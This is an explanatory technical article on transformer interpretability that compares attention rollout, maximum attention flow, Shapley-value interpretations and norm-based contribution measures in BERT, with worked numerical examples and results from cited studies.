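# Attention rollout, information flow routes and attribution graphs: what their edges mean

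## How content moves between token positions in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and almost every current language model is one. Its computation is a series of matrix multiplications and additions, too long to read step by step. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore often draw simplified pictures of it. Some of these pictures are graphs, with the input words at one end, the predicted word at the other, and lines between them to show how content from the input reached the output. What a line means depends on the arithmetic it represents.

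### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. From then on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and components in different layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A component is said to "read" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its result back in.

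Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Only the attention block lets the vector at one position affect the vector at another. The MLP transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

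Most current models also normalise the vector before each block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes layer normalisation as subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so doubling one component's output does not simply double its effect on the next component. If an analyst treats the divisor as a constant, the rest of the step is linear apart from a constant shift, and the learned scale and shift can be merged into the neighbouring matrices.

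### One attention update as a sum

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Standard code stacks their outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same result as a sum over separate heads. The update at position *i* is then

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV}$$

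Here $x_i$ is the old vector and $x_i'$ is the new one. The index *h* runs over the heads, and *j* runs over all positions up to and including *i*, since these models cannot attend to later positions. The attention weight $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the share, between 0 and 1, that head *h* gives to position *j* when it updates position *i*. Each head has its own matrix $W^{h}_{OV}$, which is the same for all positions. Inside the sum, $x_j$ stands for the normalised vector. When a layer with 12 heads updates the tenth token, it adds 120 such terms to the old vector.

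The matrix is the head's OV part, short for output-value. It is the product of two smaller matrices. The first squeezes the vector at *j* into a short one, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and the second expands the short vector to full length again, so a head carries over only what fits through this bottleneck. The attention weights come from the QK part, short for query-key:

$$a^{h}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W^{h}_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

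The head computes a score for each pair of positions, divides it by the square root of $d_h$ (the length of the short vector), and applies the softmax across all *j*, so the weights at each position sum to 1. A higher score for one source therefore lowers the weights on all the others.

Elhage and colleagues found a small defect in their one-layer models that shows the separate roles of a head's QK and OV parts. Suppose a single head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part makes the tokens "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV part uses "keep" to raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV part's output doesn't depend on which token is attending, so the head inevitably also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

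The separation also lets several graph methods run the model once to record every attention weight, then run it again with the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In a model without MLPs or normalisation, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so they can be split exactly into a contribution from each token. Real models have both, a caveat that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attaches to its own additive sketch of the residual stream. In real models, components still write to the stream by addition, but a component's response to what it reads is no longer linear.

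### Nodes, edges and paths

A node is a thing drawn in the graph, an edge is a weighted link between two nodes, and a path is a chain of edges. Paths come out of the algebra when one multiplies a model's layers out. Take a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, and leave the attention weights aside. Its output is

$$xW_U + xW^{1}_{OV}W_U + xW^{2}_{OV}W_U + xW^{1}_{OV}W^{2}_{OV}W_U$$

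where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The four terms are four paths: straight to the output, through the first head only, through the second head only, and through both. The count grows quickly. With 12 layers of 12 heads, each layer offers 13 ways onward (one of the heads, or none), which makes about 23 trillion routes before one counts positions or MLPs.

Such products do not capture all influence between heads. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence. In a text of the form "A B … A", it attends from the second A to the B and raises the probability that B comes next. It finds the B because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token to B's vector. This information enters the induction head's QK part and changes an attention weight. An analysis that freezes the attention weights does not show the earlier head's part in the result.

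Anyone building a graph of this kind therefore makes four choices. The first is what the nodes are. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vector of each token after each block, whereas Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use features, which are sparsely active units learned by an auxiliary network called a transcoder. The second is the number on each edge, which may be an attention weight, a score for how much of a sum one vector accounts for, or a linear effect of one unit on another. The third is what to hold fixed, and both methods treat attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants for a given prompt. The fourth is what to leave out. Some omission is unavoidable because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, as Ameisen and colleagues report.

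### Three meanings of "information moves from A to B"

The phrase "information flows from A to B" can mean that A is a term in the sum that makes B, that changing A changes B (a causal claim), or that B lets an observer predict A better than they could without it. The last meaning comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Researchers use nearly the same words for all three. Ferrando and Voita use "information flow" for graphs whose edges are terms in a sum. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, reserve "information flow" for the causal quantity and use "information transfer" for the predictive one. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, use "information flow" for a quantity based on Shannon's theory.

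Two heads with opposite signs are enough to pull the meanings apart. Let position *i* hold the vector (1, 0) and an earlier position *j* hold (0, 1). Two heads at *i* both give *j* an attention weight of 1. The first head's OV matrix copies the vector unchanged, and the second copies it with the sign reversed. The update is

$$(1,0) + (0,1) + (0,-1) = (1,0)$$

In the arithmetical sense, content has moved from *j* to *i* twice, in two terms that each have the same norm as the old vector at *i*. No content has moved in the causal sense, because the two terms would cancel for any other vector at *j* as long as the two heads still attended alike. The new vector at *i* contains no information about *j* that the old one lacked. A graph with one edge per head will show two strong edges from *j* to *i*, while a graph that sums the heads before measuring will show none.

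One of these meanings can also apply without another. An observer who sees the token "Obama" can guess that the token before it was "Barack", even in a model with no attention heads, where no content passes between positions. A token can also have a causal effect without supplying a term. Suppose a head's OV part maps the vector at *j* to zero. A different token at *j* could still raise the attention score there, and every other position would then contribute less because the weights sum to 1.

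A message can causally influence a channel that, on its own, reveals nothing about the message. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover show this with an example from cryptography. A sender has a message bit and a random bit. One channel carries the random bit, and the other carries a bit that is 1 only when the message and the random bit differ. A receiver with both channels can recover the message. Flipping the message always flips the bit on the second channel, yet each channel on its own is equally likely to carry 0 or 1 whatever the message is. Under their definition, an edge carries information about the message if it is informative about the message given some subset of the other edges. This definition fits the example but requires an analyst to consider edges jointly.

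Lizier and Prokopenko measured both quantities in a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that each update from their own state and that of their two neighbours. For influence one cell to the right, the causal measure averaged 0.523 bits and the basic predictive measure 0.080. Much of the gap came from regions where the cells repeat a fixed cycle. A cell's own past already predicts its next state there, so the neighbour adds nothing to the prediction, although changing the neighbour would change the outcome. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from small artificial neural networks trained on biased data. Cutting the edges with the largest flow of information about a protected attribute, such as gender, reduced the bias of the output the most. The paper also gives a counterexample,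 a neuron that holds a lot of this information but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so removing it has no effect.

### Ablation and patching

Establishing the causal sense requires an intervention. Ablation removes an internal activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the activation from another run of the model. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP output from a run on one prompt into a run on another changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France". Ordinary patching lets the change spread through everything downstream, while path patching confines it to chosen routes by changing only the copy of an output that a particular later component reads. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and added noise can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use, and that later components sometimes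 compensate for a missing one.

The result also depends on the intervention. In the pair of opposite heads above, changing the token at *j* has no effect, but ablating the first head changes the new vector at *i* to (1, −1). Ablating both restores it to (1, 0).

Real models contain approximate versions of this pair. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied language models that transcribe speech through a small trained adapter while their own weights stay frozen. In Llama 3.2-3B they found two heads in one layer that read the same value vectors and write in roughly opposite directions, with a median cosine of about −0.73, where −1 would be exact opposition. Blocking the first head from attending to the speech raised the word error rate from 3.3–3.6% to 45–56%, but blocking both heads raised it to only 3.8–7.2%. The first head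 would therefore look vital if it were ablated alone, although the joint result suggests that the model can nearly do without the pair. The cancellation is less complete in Gemma 2-2B, where blocking both heads still raised the error rate from about 4% to 15–39%. In Fedorchenko and Alumäe's account, the opposition is useful because the two heads distribute their attention somewhat differently, and subtracting one from the other leaves a signal focused more sharply on the speech for the previously generated word.

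Cancellation can also happen in sequence, when a later head removes what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces the output of one first-layer head through a four-layer model and finds that six third-layer heads together erase about 91% of it. Components in between can still use the output before it is erased. Multiplying the early head's output directly by the unembedding matrix therefore gives a misleading estimate of its contribution to the answer. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", this calculation implies that the head favours "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues got the same result after replacing the head's input with unrelated text, so the result cannot reflect anything the head took from the sentence.

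They examined one head in one small model. Measurements by Patrawala and colleagues (2025), cited in *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), suggest that a milder form is common. In five of seven model families, the average cosine between what one layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds is about −0.2. A large term in the sum is therefore weak evidence of a large effect until someone has checked whether other terms cancel it.

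Attention rollout and maximum flow, both from 2020, build their graphs from attention weights alone. Information flow routes, from 2024, score the vectors that each source adds. Attribution graphs, from 2025, link the features of a transcoder.

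## Attention rollout and maximum flow on a subject–verb agreement model

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun is closer. "The key to the cabinets" takes a singular verb because the subject is "key". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used this rule to test two ways of tracing attention from a model's answer back to its input words. They chose the task because it leaves little doubt about which word the model should use. Here that word is "key", while "cabinets" is an agreement attractor, a noun of the opposite number that can mislead the model.

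They trained a small model to read a sentence up to the missing verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. It has 6 layers with 8 heads each, and its vectors are 128 numbers long. It uses GPT-2's blocks without the mask that stops a position from attending to later ones, which makes it an encoder. Every input contains an extra classification token, and a classifier predicts the verb's number from that token's vector after the last layer. The model's accuracy is 0.96.

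In the sentences that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, the classification token's attention weights in the last layer don't single out the subject. The weights differ clearly between words in the first couple of layers but are almost uniform above the third. A weight in a high layer refers to a position whose vector has already absorbed content from many others, so attention to position 2 in layer 6 is not the same as attention to the second word. Attention rollout and attention flow both try to correct for this mixing by tracing the weights down to the input.

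### Attention weights and the residual term

Both methods start from the same graph. Each position has one node at the input and one after each layer, and edges link each node to the nodes in the layer below that it attended to. Abnar and Zuidema average each layer's eight heads into one matrix *W*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average attention weight from position *i* to position *j*.

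This matrix leaves out the residual stream, in which each position also keeps its old vector. If $V_l$ is the matrix with one row for each position's vector at layer *l*, Abnar and Zuidema simplify the update to

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\,V_l$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Every row of *W* sums to 1, so every row of *W* + *I* sums to 2. Halving the matrix brings the sum back to 1:

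$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The normalisation alone therefore guarantees that at least half of each position's weight goes to its own old vector, in every layer and for every sentence. In a real layer, the attention update can be much shorter or much longer than the vector it is added to, but the formula doesn't include either length.

The same line makes other simplifications. It omits the OV matrices, so it treats every head as if it copied vectors unchanged. For the earlier pair of heads that cancel each other, the graph would have an edge of 0.5, the maximum for an edge between two different positions, even though the heads' combined contribution is zero. The graph also averages the heads, whereas the real layer adds them, so if all eight heads merely copied, attention in the real layer would outweigh the old vector eight to one.

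The graph omits MLPs, although they can amplify or erase what attention has brought in. Later methods partly fix this by measuring the vectors that a head adds instead of using its attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema deliberately used only attention weights so that the method would apply to any network with self-attention, and they urge caution in interpreting the results for the same reason.

### Weights as proportions and weights as capacities

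Rollout takes each weight as the proportion of content that passes along an edge. If a path crosses edges of 0.5 and 0.4, it carries 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the content at its far end. The score of an input token is the sum over all paths that connect it to the output node. Matrix multiplication does this summing automatically, so the whole method for *L* layers amounts to

$$\tilde{A} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

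With a ten-token sentence and a six-layer model, 100,000 paths connect each token to the classification token's final node. Each row of the matrix product still sums to 1, so a token's rollout score is its share of the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy that lists rollout as one of the two standard attribution methods for transformers, describes the entries of each matrix as transition probabilities. On this reading, a random walk starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time with the probabilities in *A*, and a token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

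Attention flow takes the same weight as a capacity, the most that an edge can carry. A flow assigns a number $f_{uv}$ to the edge from node *u* to node *v*, under two conditions. No edge may carry more than its capacity $c_{uv}$, and at every node except the start and the end, what comes in must equal what goes out:

$$0 \le f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}$$

A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest amount that can travel from the start to the end. Abnar and Zuidema start at a hidden node, such as the final node of the classification token, end at one input token, and use this maximum as the input token's score. They solve a separate maximum-flow problem for each input token, so the scores need not sum to 1.

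In maximum flow, the weight of a path is the minimum of its edge weights, whereas rollout uses their product. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity, so their weights cannot always be added. For example, two paths through an edge of capacity 0.3 can carry at most 0.3 in total. Computing flow requires accounting for shared edges across the whole graph, which makes it slower than rollout. For a model of depth *d* and a text of *n* tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time proportional to *dn*² for rollout and *d*²*n*⁴ for flow. Doubling the length of the text therefore multiplies the time by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

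### One set of weights, two rankings

A two-layer model with three tokens is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose that the classifier reads the third position, and that the weights after the residual term are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{third row of } A_2 = (0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6)$$

Content from a token can reach the output through the first, second or third position of the middle layer. With only two layers, these three routes share no edges, so the maximum flow for a token is the sum of the smallest edge weight on each route.

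| Input token | Rollout (sum of products) | Maximum flow (sum of minima) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1×1 + 0.3×0.3 + 0.6×0.1 = 0.25 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1×0 + 0.3×0.7 + 0.6×0.1 = 0.27 | 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1×0 + 0.3×0 + 0.6×0.8 = 0.48 | 0 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

Rollout ranks token 2 slightly ahead of token 1, and maximum flow reverses the order using the same weights. The reversal comes from the second position of the middle layer. The output attends to this position with a weight of 0.3, and the position attends to token 1 with a weight of 0.3 and to token 2 with a weight of 0.7. Rollout divides the output's 0.3 in that ratio, giving 0.09 to token 1 and 0.21 to token 2. Maximum flow is computed separately for each token, so the full 0.3 can reach either one through this position. Both lower edges have enough capacity to carry it, so the difference between their weights doesn't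 affect the result.

A token's flow score is always at least as high as its rollout score. Rollout never sends more along an edge than the edge's capacity, and whatever enters a node also leaves it, so rollout is itself a permissible flow and cannot exceed the maximum. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the maximum possibility for a token's identity to reach the higher layers. They call rollout the stricter method but add that this does not make it more accurate, given how many simplifications both methods share.

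The transformer's computation gives no reason to prefer either attention rollout or maximum flow. Both rules treat content as a substance that a node must divide among its outgoing edges, but in the model, any number of heads can read the same vector without using it up.

The fixed weight of one half that rollout gives the residual stream also affects the ranking. Without the residual term, the output's attention weights in layer 2 of the example are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so raw attention would rank token 2 first by a wide margin. Multiplying the attention matrices without the residual term gives scores of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. Including it gives 0.25, 0.27 and 0.48, which reverses the order of the tokens.

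### Correlation with the effect of removing a word

Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with two independent measures of how much each input token matters. For the main one, blank-out, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. The second was input gradients, which estimate how strongly a tiny change to a token's embedding would affect the output. For each sentence, they ranked the tokens by the attention-based score and by the independent measure and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They averaged the agreement model's correlations over 2,000 test sentences. They repeated the gradient comparison on 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify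 the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model and measure | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement model, blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agreement model, gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | Raw attention | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
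| | Rollout | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| | Flow | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

In the last layer of the agreement model, raw attention has a correlation of 0.29 with blank-out, while rollout and flow, which trace the weights back to the input, both reach about 0.7. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable than rollout, mainly because flow reaches that level by the third layer, where rollout is at 0.51. The correlations vary widely between sentences, with ± values of about 0.2 to 0.3 for rollout and flow and up to about 0.5 for raw attention.

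In the first column, however, raw attention in layer 1 already correlates with blank-out at 0.69, almost as well as rollout does after six layers. Ranking the words by first-layer attention would therefore have worked about as well, without any tracing. Adding the residual term lowers the layer-1 correlation to 0.32. This drop must come from the classification token moving up in the ranking, because halving a row and adding 0.5 to one entry doesn't change the order of the other entries.

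On DistilBERT the advantage nearly disappears. The last-layer correlations are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, which Abnar and Zuidema call very low, and they vary by about 0.2 from sentence to sentence. Abnar and Zuidema also applied the methods to a pre-trained BERT that had to fill in "his" or "her". In "The author talked to Sara about … book", rollout and flow both agreed with the model's choice of pronoun. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow did. Two sentences can illustrate the methods, but they are too few to show which method is better.

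The scores also don't show which answer a word supports. In one correctly classified sentence, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to an attractor, "systems". Attention weights are never negative, so the graph can't mark a word that pulls towards the wrong answer. The calculation also leaves out the classifier, so the scores would be the same whether the model answered "singular" or "plural". In a misclassified sentence, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject. This noun was the source of the error, since changing it to a singular one flipped the model's decision.

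*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) reports a case with the opposite result. RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned to classify sentiment, gave "John is a good killer" a probability of under 1% of being positive. Adding a smiley raised this to 59%, which changed the model's answer. The flow scores still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens and gave the smiley little weight. Metzger and colleagues found heads that sent all their flow to the smiley only when they computed the flow for each head separately.

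Results are just as uneven with image classifiers, where the input tokens are image patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses a test that deletes the highest-scored patches first. Rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention 0.367, where lower is better and a random order scores about 0.48. On a second dataset, another method beat both. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that rollout's maps are highly stable under small changes to the image, but are also nearly flat and score slightly below zero on two tests of faithfulness to the model.

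All of these tests evaluate scores for input tokens. Blank-out changes a word and reruns the whole model, and the correlation compares two lists of token scores. Two graphs with very different middle-layer edges would get the same correlation if their input-token scores agreed. The layer-1 result is an example, since a graph with no multi-layer paths did about as well as one that sums 100,000 of them for each word. The figure of 0.71 therefore supports rollout for ranking the words of an agreement sentence, but it is not evidence that content from the subject travelled through any particular position in layer 3. Checking that would require intervening on the route itself, for example with path patching. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) challenges even the ranking, arguing that attention-based methods, including rollout, reveal only internal routing and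 do not measure a token's actual influence on the prediction.

### Decoders and the pull of the first token

Most current language models are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that in decoders both rollout and flow would be biased towards early tokens, which collect more attention because more positions can attend to them. They suggested normalising the weights by how many positions each token can reach, but did not try this.

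Metzger and colleagues defined flow networks for decoders and for encoder-decoder translation models. In their decoder network, edges run only from a position to itself or to later positions, and the flow ends at the last position after the last layer, where the model predicts the next token. They also require positional independence, which means that if all attention values in the network were the same number, every token should receive that number as its score, wherever it is in the text. Uncorrected maximum flow doesn't meet this condition because positions differ in how many edges they have, so Metzger and colleagues divide it by a factor meant to compensate.

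Metzger and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 as it continued "My name is John, my profession is". The flow shifted heavily towards "profession" as the model predicted "doctor". But in both GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a related model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed the most to the total flow whatever the input. For DialoGPT, they suggest the training data might explain this, since many Reddit conversations consist of very short sentences.

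A mathematical result points to a more general cause. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified decoder with one head per layer and no residual stream. They proved that, as layers are added, all the weight in the product of the attention matrices moves to the first token at an exponential rate, regardless of the text. The first position can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in every layer some weight moves from later positions to the first. The theorem applies to products, as in rollout, and not to maximum flow. It shows that the first token can score highly because of the shape of the graph rather than anything the model has learned about the text.

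The residual term does not prevent the collapse if its share is fixed. The matrix $A_1$ in the example above already includes it. Stacking ten copies of that matrix gives the third position scores of 0.81, 0.08 and 0.11, so the first token dominates although the third position keeps 0.8 of its own weight in each layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved the general version under similar assumptions. They write each layer's matrix as

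$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share of layer *t* that comes from attention, and $A_t$ is the layer's attention matrix before the residual term is added. In an infinitely deep model, later tokens keep some weight only if the shares shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. With a constant share of one half, the sum is infinite and the weight collapses onto the first token.

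Real models have a finite number of layers, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured the shares, using the lengths of the vectors before and after the attention update:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X_t\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}_t\| - \|X_{t-1}\|}{2\,\|X_t\|}$$

$X_{t-1}$ and $X_t$ are the residual stream before and after the update, and $\mathrm{Attn}_t$ is the update itself. An attention update that is short compared with the existing vectors gets a small share. On ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they compared three versions of rollout with gradient-based estimates of each position's average influence on the prediction. Their distance measure is how far the weight predicted by rollout would have to shift to match the gradient-based estimates, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for attention without a residual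 term, 0.60 for the fixed half and 0.09 for the measured shares. All three versions used the same attention matrices, so the improvement must come from the shares.

This is strong evidence against using Abnar and Zuidema's fixed half in deep decoders, but it does not settle whether a corrected rollout can be trusted for a single sentence. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged the influence profiles over 1,000 prompts to study position and remove as much content as possible. For some models, they removed content from the attention scores altogether. Their corrected version predicts that a decoder will rely more on the beginning and end of a text than on the middle, whereas the agreement task requires identifying which noun the model used.

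### Attention flows as Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who produced it together. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible joining order. The values have properties that one would want in an explanation: they add up to the whole payoff, players who contribute equally get equal values, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. Computing them exactly usually takes far too long, because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra player.

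In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that attention flow provides Shapley values with little computation. They treat the tokens of one layer as players and define a group's payoff as the total flow when only tokens in that group can carry flow. They claim that the flow leaving a token is its Shapley value. The proof requires the players to be in the same layer. No edge connects two tokens in a layer, so blocking one should lower the total by exactly that token's flow and leave the other tokens' flows unchanged. They also argue that raw attention weights, rollout scores and the effect of removing one token at a time cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases.

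Metzger and colleagues object that one token's contribution can depend on another's even when the two aren't connected. Suppose a node attends to two tokens with weight 0.5 each, and the next layer attends to that node with weight 0.5. The maximum flow is then 0.5 whether one token is present or both. The second token adds 0.5 if the first is absent and nothing if it is present, so the key step of the proof fails.

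The numerical example has the same problem. Tokens 1 and 2 have maximum flows of 0.5 and 0.4 on their own, but a total of 0.6 when only these two may carry flow. All three tokens together have a maximum flow of 1.0, although their individual flows add up to 1.5. Recomputing the flow for every group and averaging what each token adds over the six possible orders gives true Shapley values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, which differ from both the flow scores and the rollout scores.

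Ethayarajh and Jurafsky could reply that they compute the flow only once, for the whole graph, and define a group's payoff as its part of that flow. The proof then holds, but *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) objects that one graph can have many maximum flows. In the example, if all three tokens are possible destinations at once, the maximum flow is 1.0, and the tokens can receive 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Rollout's 0.25, 0.27 and 0.48 is another solution with the same total. Token 2's score therefore depends on which solution the software returns. Shapley values are unique by definition, so these scores cannot be Shapley values.

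This objection doesn't apply to the original scores, because Abnar and Zuidema solve a separate maximum-flow problem for each token and keep only the value of the maximum flow, which is unique. In a deeper graph, different solutions can still put different amounts of flow on individual edges, so a drawing of the edges that carried the maximum may show only one of several equally good solutions.

Metzger and colleagues get Shapley values by a different definition. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Each token then adds the same amount to the payoff whatever order the tokens join in, so its score is its Shapley value. They call this correspondence trivial. The same definition would turn any list of numbers into Shapley values, including the rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue are not Shapley values.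 Their argument assumes a particular payoff, in which the attention given to a missing token passes to the remaining ones.

What the payoff measures matters more for an explanation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they say it does reflect the model's confidence. Even this is doubtful for a flow that starts from a single output position, because the weights leaving that position sum to 1, so the total is always 1 however confident the model is. They also infer that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted all of the token's information about the answer. But zero flow only means that the token contributes nothing to a total of attention weights. Whether the token still affects the answer depends on the value vectors and the MLPs, which the flow network leaves out.

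### Changes in Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht first show that non-unique flows are common in practice. They build the same network twice, with edges running from the output to the input and then with all directions reversed. Both versions have the same maximum flow value. Yet the algorithm returned different flows for the two versions at every combination of text length and depth they tried, and every test sentence received different token scores.

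To obtain a single answer, they add a penalty to the optimisation problem. With *f* for the flow on an edge, *u* for its capacity and *μ* for a small positive number, the penalty is

$$-\mu \sum_{e} \big(\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big)$$

The penalty grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or the edge's full capacity, so among flows with nearly the same total, it favours those that stay away from both extremes. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, and both versions of the network now give the same scores. The choice of penalty is a convention, since any other strictly convex penalty would also give a unique flow, possibly a different one. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the payoff for a group is again its part of one flow computed for the whole graph. The proof establishes that the scores are unique, but not that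 the model would respond to the removal of a token as they suggest.

They also change the capacities. One version keeps the attention weights, averaged over heads. A second uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each weight, and a third multiplies the weight by its gradient. The last two set negative values to zero. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if the weight were slightly larger, so it depends on the value vectors, the later MLPs and the answer being studied. An edge in the gradient versions therefore means something different from an edge in Abnar and Zuidema's graph, although the algorithm still computes a maximum flow.

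Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compare 14 methods on five text-classification datasets. For each method, they mask the highest-scored 10% of the tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and average the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the method picked out tokens that mattered more to the prediction. On the IMDB film reviews, the drop was 0.329 for raw attention, 0.354 for rollout, 0.313 for flow with attention weights as capacities, and 0.498 for flow with attention weights multiplied by gradients. The gradient-weighted flow came first on every dataset except Yelp. On the four datasets other than IMDB, rollout did worse than raw attention, and flow with plain attention weights did better, though only slightly on most of them.

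Rollout's advantage over raw attention in the agreement model thus did not carry over to most of these classifiers. The version with plain attention weights also has a unique solution, so uniqueness does not explain the large improvement. That version spread its scores almost evenly over the sentence about the dog and missed "smart", while the version with gradients picked out both "cute" and "smart".

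## Attention weights and measured contributions in BERT

Attention rollout and attention flow do not account for the vector that a head's OV part produces from each source. If this vector is short, even a high attention weight adds little. Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, an encoder trained to fill in masked words. BERT-base, the version used in most of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its input begins with a classification token, and a separator token marks the end of each passage.

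### Separator tokens

In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that BERT gives remarkably high attention weights to separators, although changing these weights hardly affected its predictions of masked words. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when it finds nothing useful elsewhere. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested this idea by measuring the vectors themselves. They define the contribution of position *j* to position *i* through head *h* as a length:

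$$\left\|a^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)\right\|, \qquad f^{h}(x) = (xW^{h}_{V} + b^{h}_{V})\,W^{h}_{O}$$

The product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ is the head's OV matrix, and $b_V$ is a constant vector that BERT adds between the two.

On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, separators, classification tokens, commas and full stops had high weights but generally small contributions. For separators, the attention weight and the length of *f*(*x*) had a Spearman correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go to shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

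BERT also produces shorter vectors for common words. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of *f*(*x*) but only 0.06 with the attention weight, so an attention map does not show this effect.

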